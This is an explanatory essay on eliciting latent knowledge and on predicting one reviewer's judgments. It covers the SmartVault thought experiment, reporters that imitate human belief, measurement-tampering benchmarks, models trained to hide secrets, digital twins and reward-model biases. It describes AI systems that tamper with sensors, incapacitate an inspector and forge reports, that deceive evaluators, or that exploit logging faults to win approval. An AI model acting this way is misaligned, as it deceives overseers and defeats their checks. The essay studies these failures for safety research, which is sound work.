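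Neither experiment's new label described a judge much better than the ones in training. A neutral viewpoint lies between the progressive and conservative ones the model had already seen. In the arithmetic test, the reward formula already favoured honesty about wrong sums whenever suggestibility was below about 67%, which covers half of the training range, so the step to 0% continued a pattern that training had rewarded. Asking for an evaluator who understands things that none of the training evaluators did would be a harder test.

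The ideal evaluator is only a sentence or a percentage, and the model fills in the rest from its own associations. That may be fine for even-handedness, but a company that wants Alice's judgment needs more. It could label her past verdicts "Alice, thirty seconds with a summary" and "Alice, one hour with the full plan", and then ask for "Alice, one month with expert advisers". But the log contains no evidence of how a month of study would change her mind. If the company sometimes gave her the month, choosing the plans by an unpredictable coin flip, the label would describe a real event and the company could check the prediction against her verdicts.

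Harris and colleagues also worry that a model may treat a label as evidence of how its developers actually evaluate it, and discount a label that describes an evaluation the developers could never carry out. They expect the model to give some weight even to hypothetical labels, because a label can settle details that would otherwise be uncertain, but they say this possible failure needs more study. If a predictor did discount the label "Alice, one month with expert advisers", it might return the verdict she would reach in an hour.

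## How this relates to the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge

A predictor that models the world in enough detail may contain information that would reveal its own mistakes. If it correctly forecasts an "approve" that Alice never typed, some part of its computation probably reflects whatever put the entry there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things the people asking can't check. Christiano and colleagues worry that a model trained to answer people's questions will learn to give whatever answers people would believe. This resembles learning to predict Alice's log, but the targets differ, and a perfect predictor of Alice would count as a failure in ELK.

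### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators that can be combined in complicated ways to stop a robbery. People can't work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI relies on a learned model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. They call this model "the predictor", but it is called the video predictor here to distinguish it from the predictor of Alice's verdicts. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that would earn a good judgment.

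People can follow some action sequences from start to finish, but they can judge complicated ones only by the predicted footage. The search may find one that loses the diamond but leaves the footage unchanged. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on having enough of them, especially if the sensors have to protect the diamond from the AI itself. One possible sensor is a person who visits the vault and reports what they find. In the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates this person and writes the report itself, which would correspond to a false log entry at Alice's company.

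The video predictor forecast the misleading footage correctly, so its computation must in some sense include what makes the footage misleading. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the video predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires correct answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand, so the training cases come from a vault run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer honestly when nobody can check its answers.

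### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the video predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can infer probabilities for the others.

The two nets divide up the world differently. The video predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". Two reporters can then answer the same question by different routes:

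- The *direct translator* starts from what the video predictor has inferred about the world and converts it into values for the human nodes. For the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the one that contains the diamond and sets the human node accordingly.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage. It gives these to the human net and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

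The direct translator fills the human net with what people should believe, while the human simulator fills it with what they would believe. In the training cases people always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because only it reproduces the mistake. For the same reason, predicting the log beats predicting Alice wherever the two disagree.

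Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible way for it to fail. They can do this without claiming that real models are Bayes nets. They first tried to find better data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label the result truthfully. This rules out a reporter that imitates the observer, but a reporter that draws the best possible inferences within the human net would pass every such test and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could help people learn the physics, but training a network may discover useful regularities faster than any process that people can follow. People could also adopt the best available net themselves, but it may have no node for the diamond. The researchers then turned from the data to penalties on the reporter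 itself.

### One chain of causes with two targets

Alice's case and the SmartVault fit on a single chain:

the plan's real effects → the documents Alice sees → Alice's judgment → her typed words → the log entry → the training label

In ELK, the model is meant to report the state of the world, the first item on the chain, but may instead report what a human would believe about it. A system that defers to Alice is meant to predict her judgment but may instead predict the record. In both cases, several points on the chain fit the training labels, and the later points fit at least as well as the earlier ones.

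A reporter that reproduced Alice's beliefs exactly, including the false ones, would therefore be what ELK calls a human simulator. It would also be what the company wanted from its predictor. Christiano's counterfactual loop allows for these false beliefs because its stated aim is to do as well as a system that Alice oversees in person, and she can be fooled there too.

A reporter can also fail in both ways at once. Suppose the company wants to know whether its plans treat a supplier fairly and trains a reporter on Alice's logged answers. Some plans include a charge that the documents don't mention, and the logging software still has the ampersand bug.

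| Plan | True answer | What Alice would believe | What the log would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Storage and transport", no hidden charge | fair | fair | fair |
| "Storage and transport", hidden charge | unfair | fair | fair |
| "Storage & transport", no hidden charge | fair | fair | unfair |
| "Storage & transport", hidden charge | unfair | fair | unfair |

A reporter that has learned to predict the log tracks a record of what a human would believe. In the last row, it gives the right answer because the two errors cancel, so a spot check on that plan would be reassuring for no good reason. Fixing the bug would turn the reporter into a human simulator, which still misses every hidden charge.

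The company is better placed than the diamond's owner because it can ask Alice what she decided. She will usually know, whereas there may be nobody who knows what happened in the vault. Her reply enters training as another record, but people can use it to correct the label when the log is wrong. The designers also understand what a verdict is, even if the model has no single variable for it.

### Would ELK's penalties separate Alice from her log?

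A regularizer adds a penalty to the loss. If two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should settle on the one with the lower penalty. In Alice's case, suppose the company has a large model of its own affairs that forecasts, among other things, what the log will contain. The company attaches a reporter to this model to report Alice's verdicts. One candidate reporter reads her judgment from inside the model, and the other reads the predicted log entry.

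Penalizing long descriptions might favour honesty, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a human, while the direct translator needs only the rules that connect the predictor's net to the human's. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a video predictor with an enormous net. The human simulator's length depends only on the human net, but the translation rules may keep getting longer as more layers separate the two nets (for instance, from people to rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields), until the translator is more complex than the simulator.

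In Alice's case, the penalty probably favours the wrong reporter from the start, the one that reads the log. The company's model already forecasts the log, so this reporter only has to copy the forecast and doesn't need to contain a model of anyone. A reporter that finds Alice's judgment among the model's internal variables takes longer to describe. As with the faultless log, simplicity would favour Alice's judgment only if the company trained a predictor from scratch.

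A penalty on computation time might favour the direct translator, because it can reuse inferences that the video predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to do inference in the human net before it can answer any question. But if the training questions need only easy inferences, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator needs more as the net it has to search grows. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could handle something like an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than their earlier ones and leave open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a lasting advantage.

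In the case of Alice and her log, the result depends on which computation is penalized. If the penalty covers only the reporter's computation, copying a finished forecast of the log takes about as little as possible. If it also covers the underlying model's computation, forecasting a log entry usually takes slightly more than forecasting Alice's decision, because the model has to forecast her decision and then a few steps of software. The difference is tiny, and correctly predicting a handful of faults could outweigh it.

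The video predictor computes its forecast of the footage last. An honest reporter doesn't need to wait for that forecast, so Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing reporters for depending on downstream variables. Each reporter would be penalized for its own computation plus all the computation behind the variables it reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the model has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the model has predicted whether the people watching will notice.

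The counterexample is a robber who first makes sure that the theft will be undetectable and then decides whether to commit it. What people will believe is now settled before the robber decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter saves time if it stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it, and it will then report that a stolen diamond is safe.

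This penalty works better in Alice's case than the other two, because the log entry normally comes after her judgment, so a reporter that reads the entry is penalized for the extra steps. It fails when the model can predict the entry without working out her judgment, since predicting the entry then takes less computation. This happens if a bug copies an old verdict into the wrong row, or if a plan moves the records to a server whose default is "approve". If the training data contain a few copied verdicts, reading the entry is also more accurate than predicting Alice's judgment on those examples, and the reporter may keep reading it when it evaluates the plan with the new server.

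Christiano and colleagues consider two further penalties. The first penalizes reporters that would work with many different video predictors. The human simulator would work with any of them because it reads only the footage, and so would a reporter that copies the log. The penalty therefore favours Alice over the log, but a bad reporter can evade it by checking that it is attached to the expected model and answering nonsense otherwise, which is easy if the model has a short description. The second penalty compares answers across inputs. A verdict that flips when somebody adds an ampersand to the title would look suspicious, though a reporter could learn to appear consistent on any comparisons people can make.

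All of this assumes error-free labels. If the log contains faults, a penalty has to offset the accuracy that a model of Alice loses by not predicting them. By the earlier calculation, her model loses about 94 bits with eight faults among 10,000 labels and about 104 bits with nine. A penalty that gave her model a net advantage of 100 bits over one that predicts every fault would be enough for eight faults but not for nine.

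Christiano and colleagues note that some writers treat such errors as the core obstacle, citing Yudkowsky's argument about the button. They read him as tentatively optimistic about solving the problem for the machine learning of the time, but as expecting trouble with sufficiently powerful AI. They postpone the problem because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect data. Designers therefore need some preference for the direct translator anyway, and that preference would tolerate a few errors. They also suggest three ways to keep errors rare. The loss could count only answers that people are confident are worse than an alternative, an AI critic could point out how a person might be mistaken, and people could recheck or discard the few examples that most influence what the reporter learns. The first two mainly address misjudgments. A logging bug can attach the wrong label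 to a verdict that Alice was right to be confident about, so rechecking the verdict with her is the useful measure for her log.

### How each problem depends on the other

The company might attach a reporter to its model and ask about any entry, "Did Alice really write this?" Christiano and colleagues would count this as one of the narrow questions their delegation scheme relies on. They want ELK to distinguish the ordinary causal history of an observation from other histories that would look the same. For example, someone might have replaced the people on camera with actors, or the images might not be coming from the camera.

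Their examples don't require a theory of identity. If somebody secretly swaps a chair for a lookalike, it is plainly wrong to say the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if philosophers disagree about what makes a chair the same chair. Similarly, a person who says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France normally says it because they learned it. That explanation is false if a tiny machine in a hollowed-out part of their brain computed the word. For an "approve" in Alice's log, the ordinary explanation is that she read the plan and found it acceptable. An honest reporter could tell the company whether that explanation is true without settling every question about what counts as Alice.

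But the company has to train this reporter on cases where its staff know, or think they know, who wrote the entry. A human simulator would answer "yes" to any forgery good enough to convince the staff. Checking the log in this way therefore requires a solution to ELK.

The use that Christiano and colleagues have in mind for ELK depends in turn on predicting people. In the delegation scheme, Alice uses ELK's answers to choose the first delegate, but the AI has to predict every later choice. Each of those predictions could be about a record of a person's answers instead of the person. The resulting utility function is reliable only to the extent that the AI's predictions refer to the people themselves.

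The two problems are not completely circular, because training a reporter on easy questions about diamonds and chairs doesn't require a predictor of Alice. If the result were a direct translator, the company could use it to check Alice's log and, later, the delegates. Starting with the predictor would help much less, since even a perfect one would show only what Alice would believe about a forgery, not whether it was one. Even so, the answers to the easy questions enter training as records, which somebody has to keep accurate.

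### The impossibility theorem

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally and proves that one broad class of training methods can't guarantee a solution. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility it receives.

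Some of their terms have narrow meanings. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value, and *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy under every change of circumstances being considered. An evaluator checks the answers and rewards the ones that match its own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator needn't be human.

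Their first result of interest here concerns learnable mistakes. Let *Y* be the true answer, *E* the evaluator's answer and *o* everything the agent observes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, somewhere in training,

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y \mid o) \ne \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid o)$$

The theorem applies when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. This follows because the reward depends only on matching *E*, so the best policy gives the evaluator's answer where the two guesses differ.

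The theorem also applies to Alice's log, with *Y* as her judgment and *E* as the entry. If the ampersand bug reverses every affected verdict, a robustly capable predictor must predict the reversed verdicts. If it reverses only 30% of them, her real verdict is still the best single guess at the entry, so the mistake isn't learnable in this sense. A predictor that outputs probabilities would still gain by modelling the bug, as the accounting in bits showed. Friedl and colleagues consider only single answers, and they note that unpredictable errors may preserve the incentive to be honest.

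The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues consider two goals, one that rewards the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both goals lead to the same policies there. An agent that pursues agreement therefore looks as capable as an honest one, and the two behave differently only when the evaluator errs.

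These results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, so there is no mismatch between the agent's concepts and the developers'.
- The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, in language that both sides understand the same way.
- For the theorem on learnable mistakes, the best policy must vary with circumstances, and the agent's answers must not affect anything else that influences its reward. Even then, the theorem holds for "almost all" such environments.

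The last condition fails for Alice's company once a planner follows the predictor, because the chosen plans can change the log. This makes the problem worse, because it gives a system more ways to benefit from false entries.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for the main theorem, which shows that such a strategy *may* produce the wrong agent but not how likely that is. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could return either agent. The theorem doesn't apply to a strategy if the developers have good reason to think that it favors honest agents, whether because of a penalty, a known tendency of the training process or feedback based on the model's internal states. The paper proposes no such strategy. Its theorem formalizes Christiano and colleagues' informal argument that correct feedback can't distinguish between two reporters that always agree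 in training.

### Do models' internal states show what really happened?

If feedback on behaviour isn't enough, the next thing to try is looking inside the model. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test this. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth. In an *untrusted* set, some examples are "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't occur. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the real outcome without training on the true labels from the untrusted set.

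The main score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives a different AUROC, which measures how well the models predicted individual measurements, because a model that can't predict the measurements is unlikely to have learned what produces them.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | AUROC for predicting measurements | Detecting fake positives |
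|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A simulated diamond is still in the vault | Three checks of the vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | A fictional AI reaches its profit target | Three inquiries by an auditor | 0.92 | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
| Text properties | A passage meets a certain condition | Three properties of a rewritten passage | 0.84 | Two techniques beat the baselines |
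| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of test cases | 0.77 | The simple baselines did better than the new techniques |

The diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones were fake positives. The paper is inconsistent about how well the four successful techniques did. According to its discussion, they fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels, but according to its summary table, they nearly matched it.

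Several techniques used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. One of the better techniques trained the probe to separate cases where the measurements disagreed from trusted cases where they agreed. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with a measurement, so the probe may also recognize interference that succeeded on every measurement. Another technique trained the probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives look stranger than real ones.

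The stories also tested the original hope behind ELK, that training on easy cases generalizes to hard ones. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect on this dataset, so the information was available, but training on the easy cases had pointed the probes in the wrong direction.

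The models are old and fairly small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the discrepancies into the data instead of training an AI to produce them. They describe the diamond dataset as their least realistic. In Alice's case, her judgment would be the outcome and the log would be a measurement. The probe that learns from disagreement between measurements needs several of them, so a company with a single log couldn't use it.

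*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes another early line of work, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which probes could recover correct answers from "quirky" models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. The 2026 paper instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states.

Work from 2025 has mostly tested knowledge that researchers planted in models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that used only the model's outputs and methods that examined its internals both recovered the word. A larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025),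 trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. One replied in ways that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A language model acting as an auditor then used various techniques to try to guess the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its internals.

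A planted secret is easier to test for than tampering because the researchers know the answer and the model has learned to act on it. Eliciting the secret shows that a model can reveal something it denies, but the same technique might not reveal whether a forecast log entry came from Alice. Nobody trained the model to conceal that, and the model may not represent it in a form that people recognize.

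*MechELK* (2026) targets a broader range of hidden knowledge. Its method locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on the model to check that they aren't spurious correlations, and then adjusts the model's activations to bring the knowledge out. The paper reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive, but that figure doesn't measure how often the method "finds" knowledge the model lacks. A company checking Alice's log would need both rates, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 genuine entries would raise 100 false alarms.

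## What current models track when they predict one person's judgment

A company that can't read its predictor's internal states can still compare the predictor's output with what Alice says when asked. High agreement alone is weak evidence that the predictor models Alice. If she approves 90% of the plans she sees, a model that always predicts "approve" is right 90% of the time and contains nothing about her. A model of a typical reviewer might do even better. The typical reviewer is therefore another thing a predictor can model instead of Alice, and current research can measure this fairly well.

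### People simulated from interviews

A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on their life and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the study's current revision, the twins run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

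The main test uses 150 questions from the US General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the answer to each question they tested and dropped questions that substantially overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
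| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts improve accuracy by only about one percentage point over guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey together improve it by 13.5 points, which is two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently the person repeats their own answers.

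The study's 2024 version became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduced their own answers. Such ratios can make a predictor look more accurate than it is. On the newer figures, predicting the sample's most common answer scores 75% by the same calculation. A person's own consistency is also not a strict upper limit on a predictor's accuracy. Someone who says "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random, will agree with themselves on 68% of repeats, but a predictor that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

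Park and colleagues also checked whether each twin matched its own person more often than it matched a generic simulation with no personal information. Twins with only demographic facts matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61%. Twins with the interview and survey matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%. This is good evidence that the better-informed twins use facts about the individual.

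Some of those facts make prediction easy. The interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A model can infer this without representing how the person weighs reasons.

The interview and survey helped twins predict what people said about themselves and society, but not what they did in economic games with money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the interview and survey missed people's choices in the games by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins with demographic facts and 0.28 for a prediction of the sample's average. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Alice's verdicts are decisions too, but a log of her earlier verdicts is closer to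 the verdicts being predicted than a life story is to choices in an economic game.

### The same people with unfamiliar questions

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public dataset for building twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. Participants reproduced their own answers with an average accuracy of 81.72% across 17 tasks. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' accuracy was about 72%, or 88% of the participants' own. That first test didn't include twins built only from demographic facts, so it couldn't show how much the other answers contributed.

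Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, with 1,784 returning participants from the dataset. Most of the twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether twins that give higher answers belong to people who give higher answers.

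| Information supplied | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the language model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from the 500 answers were 0.002 more accurate than twins built from demographic facts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, but their predictions correlated better with people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation with two people who rate something 2 and 4 while their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but each is off by a point. A company could use such twins to find out whether Alice is stricter than her colleague Bob, but it couldn't rely on them for her verdict on a particular plan.

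The twins were also closer to the model's generic answers than to the people they represented, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, performed modestly at best. Some errors came from the models' knowledge. When questions had correct answers, the twins tended to give them even when the people they represented didn't. The twins also showed a strong default effect (a preference for the preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. A twin of Alice might similarly correct her mistakes, or answer the way people do in published studies.

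The two studies used different people, models, questions and scoring, so it's unclear why their results disagree. One plausible explanation is that the new questions resembled the supplied information more closely in one study than in the other. Park and colleagues' twins used attitudes to predict other attitudes, and their advantage disappeared in the games. If this explanation is right, Alice's predictor should do well on plans like those in her log, but its predictions should become more like a generic reviewer's on unfamiliar plans, where the company most needs to know what Alice herself would say.

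### A judge made from many raters

Reward models predict human ratings on a much larger scale. Developers show people two responses to a prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to give that response a higher score. They then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. This setup resembles Alice's planner and predictor, except that the ratings usually come from many people.

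Pooling different people's judgments can produce a prediction that matches none of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model gives the two responses nearly equal scores and satisfies neither user. A majority vote can also differ from every individual's judgment. Suppose three reviewers judge three plans, and each reviewer rejects a different one. Every plan gets two votes out of three, so all three pass, even though no reviewer would approve all three.

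The labels also don't show why a rater preferred a response, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that the responses people prefer tend to be longer, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what they prefer. A reward model that favours agreement may therefore predict its raters' preferences accurately. To find out whether it favours agreement more than they do, researchers need people's judgments of responses that differ in only one respect.

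In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the added features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

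This could come from the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The raters may have liked something else about those responses, but a model that scores jargon higher would also fit the labels. Further training on pairs that penalized these features reduced the disagreement only to 32.5%.

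Newer reward models still have such problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including some of the best available. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized correct answers for being long. A planner that follows such a model could gain approval by making its summaries sound more certain, even if Alice would prefer to be told the risks honestly.

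### Does personalization recover the individual?

Personalized reward models are meant to learn about each user instead of predicting a pooled judge. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, check this by predicting one user's choices with the preferences they fitted to another. If the model has learned about individuals, these predictions should be less accurate than those made with the user's own preferences.

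One method represents each user's preferences as a part that everyone shares plus a personal adjustment. On artificial users given different preferences, a model fitted to a user predicted that user's choices more accurately than a model fitted to someone else, by 40 percentage points. On two datasets of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero. The Community Alignment test used 200 people with a median of 225 recorded choices each. Removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the shared part beat the original reward model by about three points.

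The method can find strong individual preferences in realistic data. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they point out that real preferences may be weaker or take a form the method misses, so the 54% accuracy on the original data doesn't show that the users all wanted the same things.

They also found a real case of a model that learned the record. The code released with LoRe, an earlier personalization method, stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Accuracy on data set aside for testing was about 98%, because those data contained the same fault. After the researchers corrected the format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. This is a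 more extreme form of the ampersand bug, because the fault affected nearly every example and the model had little need to learn preferences.

Other work finds some gain from personalization. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested models on 2,830 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was written to meet a user's particular criteria and the other to avoid them. They compared four personalized methods with an ordinary reward model trained from the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

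| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO (personalized) | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL (personalized) | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL (personalized) | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| SynthesizeMe (personalized) | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| InternLM2-7B, with no user information | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |

Two methods gained six to ten points in two of the three subjects, but a general reward model that had no information about the users beat every personalized one. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which also had no user information in this test, got the highest score in any subject, 75.94%, but it had also written the responses. Human annotators rated the preferred responses somewhat higher for general helpfulness, so a model could often choose correctly without information about whose criteria applied. The benchmark has only one question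 per user, which puts methods that learn from a longer history at a disadvantage.

A related field predicts how individual annotators will label a text, for example as offensive or not. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling each annotator worked better than modelling the majority, even with few labels per person if the texts were highly controversial. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites a study in which such models did no better than a model that used only the text when predicting annotators who weren't in the training data. So personal records can help, especially where people disagree, but Alice's log may contain little information specific to her if it consists mostly of plans that any competent reviewer would approve.

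### Simulated users who know more

The difficulty may grow with the person's expertise. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates people learning about a subject from an AI assistant. It divides the subject into concepts and records how well the simulated user understands each one. Fixed rules update this record after every reply. Under these rules, a user can't master a concept before its prerequisites and absorbs less when a reply introduces too much at once.

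The researchers compared KnowSim with 705 sessions in which real people used assistants with different models or teaching styles. They used a test to sort the people into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. For each pair of assistants, they checked whether KnowSim and the people favoured the same one, leaving out pairs that people hardly distinguished. Chance agreement would be 50%.

KnowSim agreed with people in 27 of 37 comparisons on mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 on questions from professional fields (74%). In mathematics, agreement was 100% for novices, 50% for intermediate users, and 58% (14 of 24) for intermediate and advanced users combined. On the professional questions, it was 83% for novices, 80% for intermediate users, and 62% for advanced users. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices mainly care about understanding the material, which KnowSim tracks, while people who know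 more also judge a session by other things.

The numbers are small, and they describe group averages, so they can't show whether a simulated user resembles any particular person. They are still a reason for caution about Alice, who presumably reviews plans because she knows more than most people. The mathematics sessions also included tests before and after, and people who rated a session more highly tended to have learned less from it (a correlation of −0.27), so even a perfect predictor of those ratings would be a poor guide to what helped the people who gave them.

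### A test for Alice's predictor

The twin and reward-model studies score predictions against recorded answers, so they can't tell a person from an accurate model of that person's record. Testing on ordinary plans wouldn't help the company much with this either. Suppose Alice's colleagues agree with her on 90% of plans, and the log misreports her verdict on 0.1%. Over 1,000 plans, a perfect model of her colleagues would disagree with her about 100 times, and a perfect model of the log about once. Ordinary plans also wouldn't expose an impostor, which would agree with her on every plan until it had a reason not to.

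An informative test needs plans on which the candidates differ. Because only two verdicts are possible, Alice's verdict, the one in her log and her colleagues' verdict can't all differ on the same plan, so the test needs several kinds of plan. The ampersand bug is useful here because the company knows what it does. The predictor may also have learned to model the average reviewer and then apply the bug.

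| Plan | Alice | Her log | Average reviewer | Average reviewer plus the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampersand, and colleagues agree with Alice | approve | reject | approve | reject |
| No ampersand, and colleagues disagree | approve | approve | reject | reject |
| Ampersand, and colleagues disagree | approve | reject | reject | approve |

Each column has a different pattern, so the three kinds of plan together can distinguish all four possibilities. The company also needs matching plans that Alice rejects. Otherwise a model that approves everything would look like a perfect model of her.

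The company could run the test as follows.

1. It picks plans at random and asks Alice to judge them under the same conditions as a normal consultation. Someone writes her verdicts on paper, so they never pass through the logging software, and keeps them out of the training data.
2. Several colleagues judge the same plans independently.
3. Two weeks later, Alice judges again the plans on which she disagreed with most of her colleagues. The company keeps those on which her verdict hasn't changed.
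4. Staff make two versions of each plan, one with "and" in the title and one with an ampersand, and confirm that the change makes no difference to Alice.
5. They run the predictor on every version, along with two controls: the same model trained without Alice's log, and one trained on Bob's.

Alice judges the disagreements again in step 3 because some of them will be slips, meaning verdicts that are wrong by her own standards. Suppose she really disagrees with her colleagues on 10% of plans and has a 5% chance of a slip each time she judges one. Out of 400 plans, she would appear to disagree on about 56, and 18 of those would be slips. After she judged the 56 again, about 37 would remain, and only about one would be a slip. Both rounds together would take 456 judgments, or about six and a half weeks at ten consultations a day.

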